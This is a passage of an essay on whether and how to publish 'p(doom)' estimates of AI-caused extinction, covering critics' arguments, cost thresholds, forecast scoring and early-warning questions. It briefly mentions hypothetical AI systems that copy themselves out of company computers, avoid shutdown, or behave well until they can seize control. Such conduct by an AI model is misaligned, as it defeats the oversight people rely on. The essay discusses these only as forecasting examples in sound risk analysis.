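An experiment could answer both questions. Researchers would recruit a representative sample and ask everyone for their own estimate of extinction within ten years. A dated question of this kind isn't new, since Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults about extinction within 10 and 50 years. Participants would then read a short news report about an invented AI researcher, with one detail varied at random:

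- The researcher puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at 1%.
- The researcher puts it at 10%.
- The researcher puts it at 30%.
- The researcher says only that AI could kill all humans within ten years.
- The report is about something else, for comparison.

Afterwards, people would explain in their own words what the researcher had claimed. They would also say how likely the researcher thinks humanity is to survive the ten years, give their own estimate again, and choose between policies with different costs. Someone who reads "10%" and answers that the researcher sees a 90% chance of survival has understood the number. If people who read 1% and people who read 30% end up equally worried, they are responding to the word "kill" rather than the percentage.

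A second version could keep the 10% but remove the deadline, as many headlines did, or add the 90% chance of survival. The researchers should question people again a few weeks later, because a headline may alarm someone for only a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misreadings from 10% to 15%, they would need about 700 people in each group. With five groups, that is 3,500 people, fewer than Westwood and colleagues surveyed about an invented Senate race.

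## Deciding whether to publish a number

Some people who responded to Hubinger's post argued that he shouldn't have given a number. Two years earlier, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) had published the most detailed criticism of such numbers, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify, but they accept that a one-off event can have a probability and don't ask forecasters to stop publishing.

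### The argument for ignoring the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the political principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, the people who lose out are entitled to a reason. A forecaster's estimate of 10% is a reason only if the forecaster can justify it.

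A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar cases. Car insurers do this, and choosing a different group of drivers might change their estimate by 20%, which they can tolerate. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

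Even a long record of past events may not help much in estimating the chance of extreme ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a curve that researchers fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone, which gives a 3 in a billion chance over 50 years. If the curve bent downwards very slightly, the chance would be at least a thousand times smaller.

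Forecasters can also reason from a model of how the event would happen. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have seen to how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the sky enough to ruin agriculture. But an AI catastrophe depends on inventions and government decisions, and nobody has equations for these.

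Multiplying guessed probabilities is a poor substitute for a model. In 2015, as titotal recounts, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming six stages, each with a 50% chance of survival. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances of surviving the later ones should rise.

Without similar cases or a model, forecasters have only their judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. A good record of forecasting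 elections or wars also gives little reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction, because those events are so different from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and some people give a high p(doom) to show commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for making laws, but it isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low.

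Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a probability that no observation could correct gives information only about the speaker, not about the world. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had said that COVID-19 killed 10% of the people it infected, hospital data would soon have shown that the figure was far too high. Nothing comparable would correct a p(doom). The essay also accuses people of calling the number a rough heuristic when challenged, but then using it to decide where to spend money.

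### What the 2026 critics added

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that when a well-known expert gives a p(doom), the public has to trust the expert's reputation because there is no method to inspect. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly objects to Hubinger's post because most people who hear "10%" from someone who leads a research team at Anthropic will assume that it rests on expertise and evidence. Gold wants AI researchers to keep warning people and explaining what could go wrong, without giving a number.

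Shendruk adds that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as scams that use faked videos. This objection applies to the subject more than to the percentage, since a warning without a number could be just as distracting. Her article also misstates Hubinger's deadline as 2030.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what the forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help someone decide. Even an accurate forecast may not help. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI.

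Some people who are very worried about AI agree with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own estimate is above 95%, objects in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that the chance of doom depends on what people do about it, that two people can give the same number for very different reasons, and that most people have no training in giving probabilities. He compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. The same post quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who refused to give an interviewer a number because asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

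*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes a modest use for the number, which is deciding what to discuss with someone at a leading AI company. If that person's p(doom) is below 1%, the discussion needs to cover whether the danger is real. If it is 80%, the discussion can go straight to what the person should do about it. This seems a good reply to Harford when two people have time to talk, but it doesn't help a newspaper reader, who can't ask a follow-up question.

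### The case for giving a number

Forecasters who use vague words are hard to prove wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance. When a vaguely predicted event doesn't occur, the forecaster can say that it nearly did or that it still will. A number with a deadline makes these excuses harder to use.

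Numbers also carry information that words lose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them into the usual verbal categories made them less accurate. But all of those forecasts could be checked against what happened, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 10% chance of extinction from a 5% one.

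Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that giving a number isn't a claim to expertise. You should give a 50% chance of heads both for a coin you know is fair and for one you think is biased in an unknown direction, even though you know much more about the first. On this view, a researcher can say "10%" and admit to knowing very little. But Gold's complaint is about how listeners interpret the number, and a speaker who knows that people will mistake it for a measurement should say in the same sentence that it isn't one.

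Supporters of forecasting also say that numbers make disagreements easier to examine. Suppose a sceptic gives an AI catastrophe a 1 in a million chance, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic also says such an attack would raise the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because the chance of a catastrophe following such an attack would be 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's estimate for all AI catastrophes. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had only said "negligible" and "more worrying".

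### The number inside every policy

Supporters of publishing also argue that decisions rely on an implicit probability even when nobody states a number. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that beliefs about one-off events underlie policy decisions such as trade deals and cuts to nuclear stockpiles. A government that spends nothing on a risk, for example, is acting as if the risk were too small to matter.

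The American judge Richard Posner calculated the probability implied by spending on the asteroid threat, according to Reason. He valued the loss from a strike that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion. By his figures, spending at the time was about $4 million a year, which made sense only if the yearly chance of such a strike was about 1 in 769 million. Astronomers put the chance at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million, which would justify spending $30–60 million a year if the money could prevent the strike.

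An implied probability is better treated as a threshold than as someone's belief, because the government may not have thought about asteroids, or may have found nothing useful to buy. A road, similarly, is worth salting once the chance of freezing is high enough. If a measure costs C and removes a fraction *r* of a risk that would cause a loss L, it is worth buying when the probability of that loss is above C / (*r*L).

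Posner values a life at about $2 million, so human extinction would be a loss of about $16 quadrillion for 8 billion people. The costs and effects below are invented to show how the threshold works.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth buying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans and incident reports | $10 billion | 1% | 0.006% |
| Compulsory outside testing | $500 billion | 10% | 0.03% |
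| A long halt to training more capable models | $100 trillion | 50% | 1.25% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. At those estimates, both groups would support the first two measures and disagree only about the halt. So a policymaker often doesn't need a precise estimate, but still has to judge whether the risk is above or below some threshold.

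A measure's effect on the risk can matter more than the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to make extinction more likely. If they are right, *r* is negative and no probability of extinction, however high, would justify a halt. The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, whether the chance fell from 30% or from 1%. But this calculation requires an estimate of the reduction, and the evidence for that may be even weaker than the evidence for p(doom).

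The table also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations. At a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year, so one person's guess could seem to justify almost any policy. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations. Their argument is strongest for cheap measures, which would still be worth funding if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

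### What follows if the estimates are unreliable

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can forecast extinction, they can be confident that restricting AI would make it more likely. I think the reader is right. Their claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, with no better reference class than a p(doom) has, and treating the risk as zero is a guess too.

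Widening the range isn't neutral either. In a survey that titotal describes, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction by AI before 2100. The researchers then showed members of the same group examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Averaging the two medians gives 1%, almost all of it from the higher one, so the result depends mostly on who supplied the top of the range.

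People who know little about a rare event may also choose a high number because a low one sounds overconfident. Titotal imagines a man who tries to be modest by giving a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises philosophers who give an implausible claim a "nontrivial" probability without new evidence and then base their argument on the enormous stakes.

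Unreliable estimates don't justify ignoring the risk, or acting as if it were 10% just because we can't rule that out. Anyone who relies on the top of the range has to argue for it separately, for example by describing how AI could escape human control and citing tests in which models took some of the necessary steps.

### How much an insider's number should count

The forecasting record of experts in general is a better reason for caution than Hubinger's short career. In an earlier study that Tetlock and colleagues describe, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions about world affairs. They tended to be overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Gold points out that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and has less than ten years of professional experience, but I don't think that counts for much, because nobody has experience of human extinction.

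How much people know about AI doesn't settle the question either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Still, an employee of an AI company may have seen models, test results or accidents that outsiders haven't. Astral Codex Ten compares an expert's probability to the statement that climatologists believe in global warming, which is a sign that the experts have arguments worth looking up, though not an argument in itself. The comparison is fair if the arguments are public, but then outsiders can read the published papers and don't need to rely on the insider's job title. They can't check an insider's 10% if it rests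 on confidential evidence.

An interviewer can find out whether an insider's estimate rests on inside knowledge by asking, "What have you seen at work that would change my mind?" If the insider has seen nothing like that, the estimate deserves about as much weight as one from any other well-informed person.

### A memo, a survey and a post

A number is most useful in a policy memo, where the reader has a decision to make and can ask questions. According to Lawfare, Henry Kissinger described policymaking in 1973 as "making complicated bets about the future" and wished for estimates of the odds. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that numbers alone persuade few people, and that policymakers also want an explanation and advice on what to do now.

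Officials can also attach very different meanings to the same figure. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan gave a p(doom) of 15% and described herself as an optimist about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor set the level for optimism about a thousand times lower. A memo can prevent this confusion by stating the threshold for action beside the estimate, as in "outside testing is worth its cost above 0.03%, and our estimate is between 0.4% and 3%".

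Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect many researchers' estimates and publish a combined figure. I wouldn't go that far. The median is the least useful part of a survey, but the spread of answers can show how much the experts disagree, and repeating the survey can show whether they are changing their minds. Since the wording of a question can change the answer 600,000-fold, survey designers should ask about very small risks in more than one way and publish every set of answers.

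Gold's advice works best for social media. Hubinger included a deadline in his post, and most headlines still dropped or changed it. Someone who posts a number should expect strangers to see it without its deadline, conditions or reasons. Unless the number still makes sense without them, it is better to post the reasons and link to the estimate.

### What the alternatives leave out

Critics of p(doom) suggest several other ways to discuss the danger. Each one leaves out something that a reader might need.

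| Instead of a number | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| A written scenario | How a disaster could happen, and where someone could stop it | How likely it is |
| Ordered levels, such as "minor" to "catastrophic" | Which risks look worse than others | How far apart the levels are |
| "The risk is too high to accept" | The speaker's conclusion | The estimate, and how much risk the speaker would accept |
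| Policies that make sense at any plausible estimate | What to do now | Whether to take costly steps that pay only if the risk is high |

Scenarios would have helped Harford's mainframe company, which had a forecast but no picture of the future. But adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing and less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only a 17% chance.

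Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probabilities. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic (2020) presents this as a way to reconcile two camps that often see themselves as opponents. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) says it could help leaders decide what to prepare for first. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a version from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus, in which users identify the forces that are both most important to a policy and most uncertain, and forecasters then answer questions about them. For AI, a forecaster could give no probability of extinction but estimate the chance that a model copies itself out of a company's computers by 2028.

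Ordered levels work better when readers can see how the experts spread their answers. In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and MIT FutureTech shows the average result as a heatmap. But the top level covers both a million deaths and human extinction, so it can't replace an estimate of extinction.

People who agree that the risk is "too high to accept" may later disagree. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and would accept 0.01%, while another puts it at 50% and would accept 10%. Both could sign the same open letter calling the risk too high. If new safeguards then convinced both that the risk was 0.5%, the second would be satisfied and the first would still want AI development to stop.

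Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction than for a probability. This gets them talking about what to do, and "an international treaty" is a more informative answer than "40%". But one commenter asked whether the policy would have to lower the chance of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. People can't name a minimum policy without choosing such a threshold, so they still have to settle on a probability.

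Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Cosmos Institute similarly suggests funding several approaches at once, starting with cheap, easily reversed steps, and agreeing in advance which observable harms would trigger stronger action. Governments already prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is.

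These are sensible first steps, but "helpful even if the risk is negligible" is too strict as a general test. Fire insurance fails it, because insurance isn't worth buying if the chance of a fire is negligible. A government that applied the test to everything would never buy protection whose only benefit was preventing a catastrophe.

### When to publish and when to refuse

The critics' advice not to publish a number is better when the number wouldn't affect the decision. If a measure is worth adopting whether p(doom) is 0.1% or 10%, its supporters can leave the number out and spend their time showing that the measure works. Researchers should also refuse to give a number when an interviewer wants an instant figure for an undefined "doom", or when they can't explain why they would say 10% and not 1%. They can instead describe the evidence that worries them and say that they don't know how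 to turn it into a percentage.

The case for publishing is stronger when someone recommends a measure whose benefits outweigh its harms at some plausible estimates but not at others. A scientist who wants governments to halt AI training because of a 10% risk should publish the 10%, the reasons for it and the estimate below which they would drop the proposal. Narayanan and Kapoor's own principle supports this, because the people a halt would hurt can't challenge a number that the scientist keeps private. A company that builds a more powerful model because it considers the risk low enough should likewise publish its estimate and the level of risk at which it would stop.

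## Defending an estimate that cannot be scored

Critics can fairly ask what track record supports a published AI estimate. Even presidential election forecasters, who get a result every four years, don't have a good answer. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* how many elections it would take to show that a skilled forecaster is better than a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin.

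### Ninety-six years to beat a coin

In their calculation, the forecaster picks the winner correctly with a fixed probability *p*, the pundit is right half the time, and whoever has more correct picks is ahead. If *p* is 75%, the forecaster is ahead after one election with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, and behind with probability 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%. They are tied the other half of the time.

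For *T* elections, the chance that the forecaster is ahead is the sum, over every pair of scores in which the forecaster's score *z* is higher than the pundit's score *y*, of

[C(*T*, *z*) × *p*^*z* × (1 − *p*)^(*T* − *z*)] × [C(*T*, *y*) × 0.5^*T*]

where C(*T*, *z*) is the number of ways to choose *z* elections out of *T*. After 24 elections, the forecaster has 18 correct picks on average and the pundit has 12. That lead of six has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the pundit draws level or wins slightly less than 5% of the time. Twenty-four elections take 96 years.

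| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed for a 95% chance of being ahead | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% comes from FiveThirtyEight's record, which was three of the last four winners when Grimmer and colleagues wrote. The calculation favors forecasters because it assumes that their skill never changes and that each election is independent of the one before.

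It takes far longer to tell two good forecasters apart than to tell a good forecaster from someone who always says 50%. Suppose the favourite has an 89% chance of winning each presidential election, the chance FiveThirtyEight's last 2020 forecast gave Joe Biden. A forecaster who always says 89% would need seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who always says 50%. To have the same chance against a rival who always says 85%, the forecaster would need 647 elections, or 2,588 years.

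Each election also produces results from 50 states, but these add less than they seem to, because polling errors in different states tend to go the same way. If a forecaster calls *N* states in each of *T* elections, the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ) / (*NT*) + σ²ρ / *T*

where σ² is the variance for a single state and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same year. More states shrink only the first term. If ρ were 0.2, the 50 states would be worth fewer than five independent results, and even a thousand states couldn't be worth more than five.

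Grimmer and colleagues also simulated thousands of years of elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right. Even so, they needed state-level Brier scores from 14 to 22 elections to reliably distinguish that model from four weaker ones, including FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast.

The record of real election forecasts shows how easily a short run can mislead. Forecasts based on polls came closer to the national vote in 2008 and 2012 than forecasts based on the economy and other "fundamentals", but the fundamentals forecasts came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points.

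### The forecasters' replies

Andrew Gelman objects that scoring forecasts only on whether they picked the winner discards most of the information. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, he points out that nobody who had looked at the evidence would have tossed a coin in 1984 or 1996, when one candidate was far ahead. Forecasters predict the margin as well as the winner, and a forecast that gets the margin of a landslide right to within two points deserves more credit than one that happens to pick the winner of a near tie. Gelman thinks scoring margins would show much sooner that good forecasts beat coin tosses.

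G. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight also wanted forecasters scored on vote shares, and he suggested comparing them with a tougher benchmark than a coin toss, such as a pundit who assumes that each state will vote as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi described a test that uses betting markets. An imaginary trader starts with a budget and uses the model's probabilities to buy and sell at real market prices as the forecast changes. The test measures how much money the trader makes or loses. Sethi suspects that a trader who used coin-toss probabilities would lose very large sums.

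Grimmer and his co-authors weren't persuaded by the older elections. They replied that a forecaster with 85% accuracy who had started in 1980 wouldn't reliably beat coin flips until 2028, and would need longer to beat a better-informed pundit.

Gelman seems right about coins, since a margin is better data than a win. But he agrees with his critics that we can't use election results to choose between reasonable forecasts, which is the point that matters most for AI. We can use results to rule out very bad forecasts, such as the 99% for Hillary Clinton, but there are too few elections to do more, and the models keep changing.

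### What a quiet decade shows

Suppose someone is evenly split between two views of AI. On one view, the risk of catastrophe is 10% per decade, and on the other it is 1%. A decade then passes without a catastrophe. The probability this person should now give to the 10% view is

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 47.6%

After ten years without a catastrophe, the person's belief in the 10% view has fallen from 50% to about 48%, and their overall estimate for the following decade has fallen from 5.5% to 5.3%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take 31 quiet decades to push belief in the 10% view below 5%. A catastrophe in the first decade would raise that belief to 91%, but there might be no survivors to update the estimate.

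So survival barely counts against a 10% estimate and doesn't support it, but it counts more strongly against much higher estimates. The table starts from the same even split between a 1% risk per decade and a higher one.

| Higher estimate, per decade | Belief in it after one quiet decade |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Someone who gives a catastrophe a 99% chance within ten years is making a claim that the calendar can all but refute.

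Quiet years are even weaker evidence against an estimate if the forecaster expects the danger to grow. If the yearly risk starts at 0.01% and doubles every year, the total risk over the first five years is only about 0.3%. This is a legitimate defence if the forecaster published the yearly figures at the start, but it looks like an excuse if they first mention them after five quiet years.

People can judge an election forecast partly by whether the winner won by a single point or in a landslide. A decade without a catastrophe has no such margin, so forecasters need other evidence that arrives sooner than the event itself.

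### Short-run questions from the same people

The most obvious evidence is how the same forecasters did on questions that have already resolved. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the 169 experts and superforecasters performed.

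Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

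Each outcome favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this repeats the mistake of treating 50 states as 50 independent tests. A general advance in AI raises all these scores together, so the combined weight of the evidence is well below 65 to 1.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and clearly better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

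The institute then checked whether short-run scores correlated with estimates of long-run risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So neither worried nor sceptical forecasters can cite a good short-run record as proof that the other side is wrong. The scores came from 38 questions, many of them about energy and weapons, which makes them a noisy measure of skill, so the institute could have missed a weak connection.

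The errors in forecasting AI progress still matter for anyone whose low estimate relied on slow progress. The expert panel's median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A superforecaster who gave 0.4% in 2022, partly because AI seemed far from Olympiad mathematics, should have revised that estimate in 2025 or explained why AI's Olympiad medal made no difference.

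Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have done so every year. As an example, he cites their summer 2026 forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Some of the experts he describes don't think this pattern is a real problem.

Short-run questions would be better evidence if they were more directly related to the danger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which about half the questions concerned tests of AI's ability to do AI research. The others covered real-world effects, including cyberattacks that use AI and people losing control of AI systems.

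Even an excellent record over one or two years may not carry over to 2100. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, calls proven short-run forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little it could use. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. In a 1964 forecast, for example, a central data storage facility would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could mean thousands of users or billions. Most of the old forecasts gave no level of confidence, and few came with a simple rule for comparison. Future researchers will have the same trouble with today's p(doom) figures unless forecasters write them more carefully.

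### What would change each side's mind by 2030

Researchers can ask forecasters which events in the next few years would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A 2023 project tried this for eight weeks with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

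The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, not because of the discussions.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If no such system appeared, the concerned participants would become somewhat less worried. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap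 between a typical pair from the two groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The two groups disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

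Two such people could therefore still be arguing in public after 2030, even if both were honest and kept every promise to revise. They may disagree less about what to do than about the probability, though. One sceptic said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high.

### Finding better early-warning questions

A related project tried to find more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. They call the result a tree because an event could have further events branching from it. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution rules.

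Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what their probability of extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't. A question scored well if the answer was likely to change that probability a lot. Questions about shocking events that were almost certain not to happen scored badly. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of what a forecaster would gain by learning whether AI causes extinction.

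The best question, about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffective, scored 6.3%. Another, which scored 3.6%, was about whether AI systems will take certain kinds of control over people's lives by 2030, such as restricting the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

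Only eight people rated the questions, so that ratio could easily be too high or too low. The superforecasters were also sceptical of AI risk and the experts were worried about it, so the project can't show whether the two groups preferred different questions because of their training or their existing views. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether the forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. This would test whether they were honest about what would change their minds, but it wouldn't show whose estimate of extinction was right.

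A single researcher can use the same method without 24 interviews. Suppose the researcher gives a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2040. The early-warning question is whether, by the end of 2030, a company has to shut down an AI system that copied itself to outside computers against instructions. The researcher could publish three further numbers:

- The chance that this happens is 25%.
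- If it happens, the estimate of catastrophe will rise to 10%.
- If it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 2%.

These numbers are consistent with the original 4%, because 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Readers can now hold the researcher to a promise after four years instead of fourteen.

### Smaller disasters as evidence

Harms that fall short of catastrophe may be the closest thing AI has to a vote margin. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast both catastrophes and much smaller disasters. Harford notes that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks.

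The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The questions about AI-related epidemics, cyber incidents and AI systems acting against people's intentions have several levels of severity. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so financial damage alone can meet it.

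These thresholds can make a forecast easier to test. Suppose the person split between a 10% and a 1% risk of catastrophe per decade learns that people who hold the 10% view also see a 30% chance of a disaster that reaches the 100,000-death threshold within the decade, while people who hold the 1% view see a 5% chance. If no such disaster happens, the person's belief in the 10% view should fall from 50% to 42%, a larger drop than a decade without catastrophe would cause alone. If one does happen, it should rise to 86%.

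The calculation works only if both sides commit to the smaller forecasts in advance. It also assumes that the smaller disasters are related to the large one. A worried forecaster might expect a capable AI to behave well until it could take control, so a decade without disasters would not reassure them. A sceptic might expect many expensive cyberattacks but no threat to humanity. For either of them, the answers to AIRO's smaller questions would provide little evidence about the catastrophe.

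The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The human experts' unconditional estimate was 2%.

Treating the models' 6% as a correction of the experts would be a mistake. One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions in July 2026. But all four models in the group came from OpenAI or Anthropic and were probably trained on much of the same text, so their forecasts aren't independent. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. He adds that AI forecasters, like humans, tend to underestimate AI progress.

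The institute is also testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, then replay the game many times to count how often an outcome follows, which they can't do with real historical events. The tests may show whether a forecaster understands cause and effect, though one that forecasts Freeciv well could still forecast AI poorly.

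### Checks that need no outcome

Readers can find some mistakes in a forecast on the day it appears. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be lower than the chance by 2030, and a catastrophe caused by AI can't be more likely than one from any cause. AIRO's launch figures pass both tests. Its figures for catastrophe from any cause were 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100, each higher than the figure for AI alone by the same date.

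Forecasts for several deadlines also imply a risk for each period between them. If the chance is 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, the chance between those dates, if nothing has happened by the end of 2030, is (6% − 0.47%) / (1 − 0.0047), or about 5.6%. Spread over 20 years, this is roughly 0.29% a year.

| Period | Chance of an AI catastrophe by its end (AIRO) | Implied average risk per year |
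|---|---|---|
| 12 months from September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| The rest of the time to the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2031–2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2051–2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

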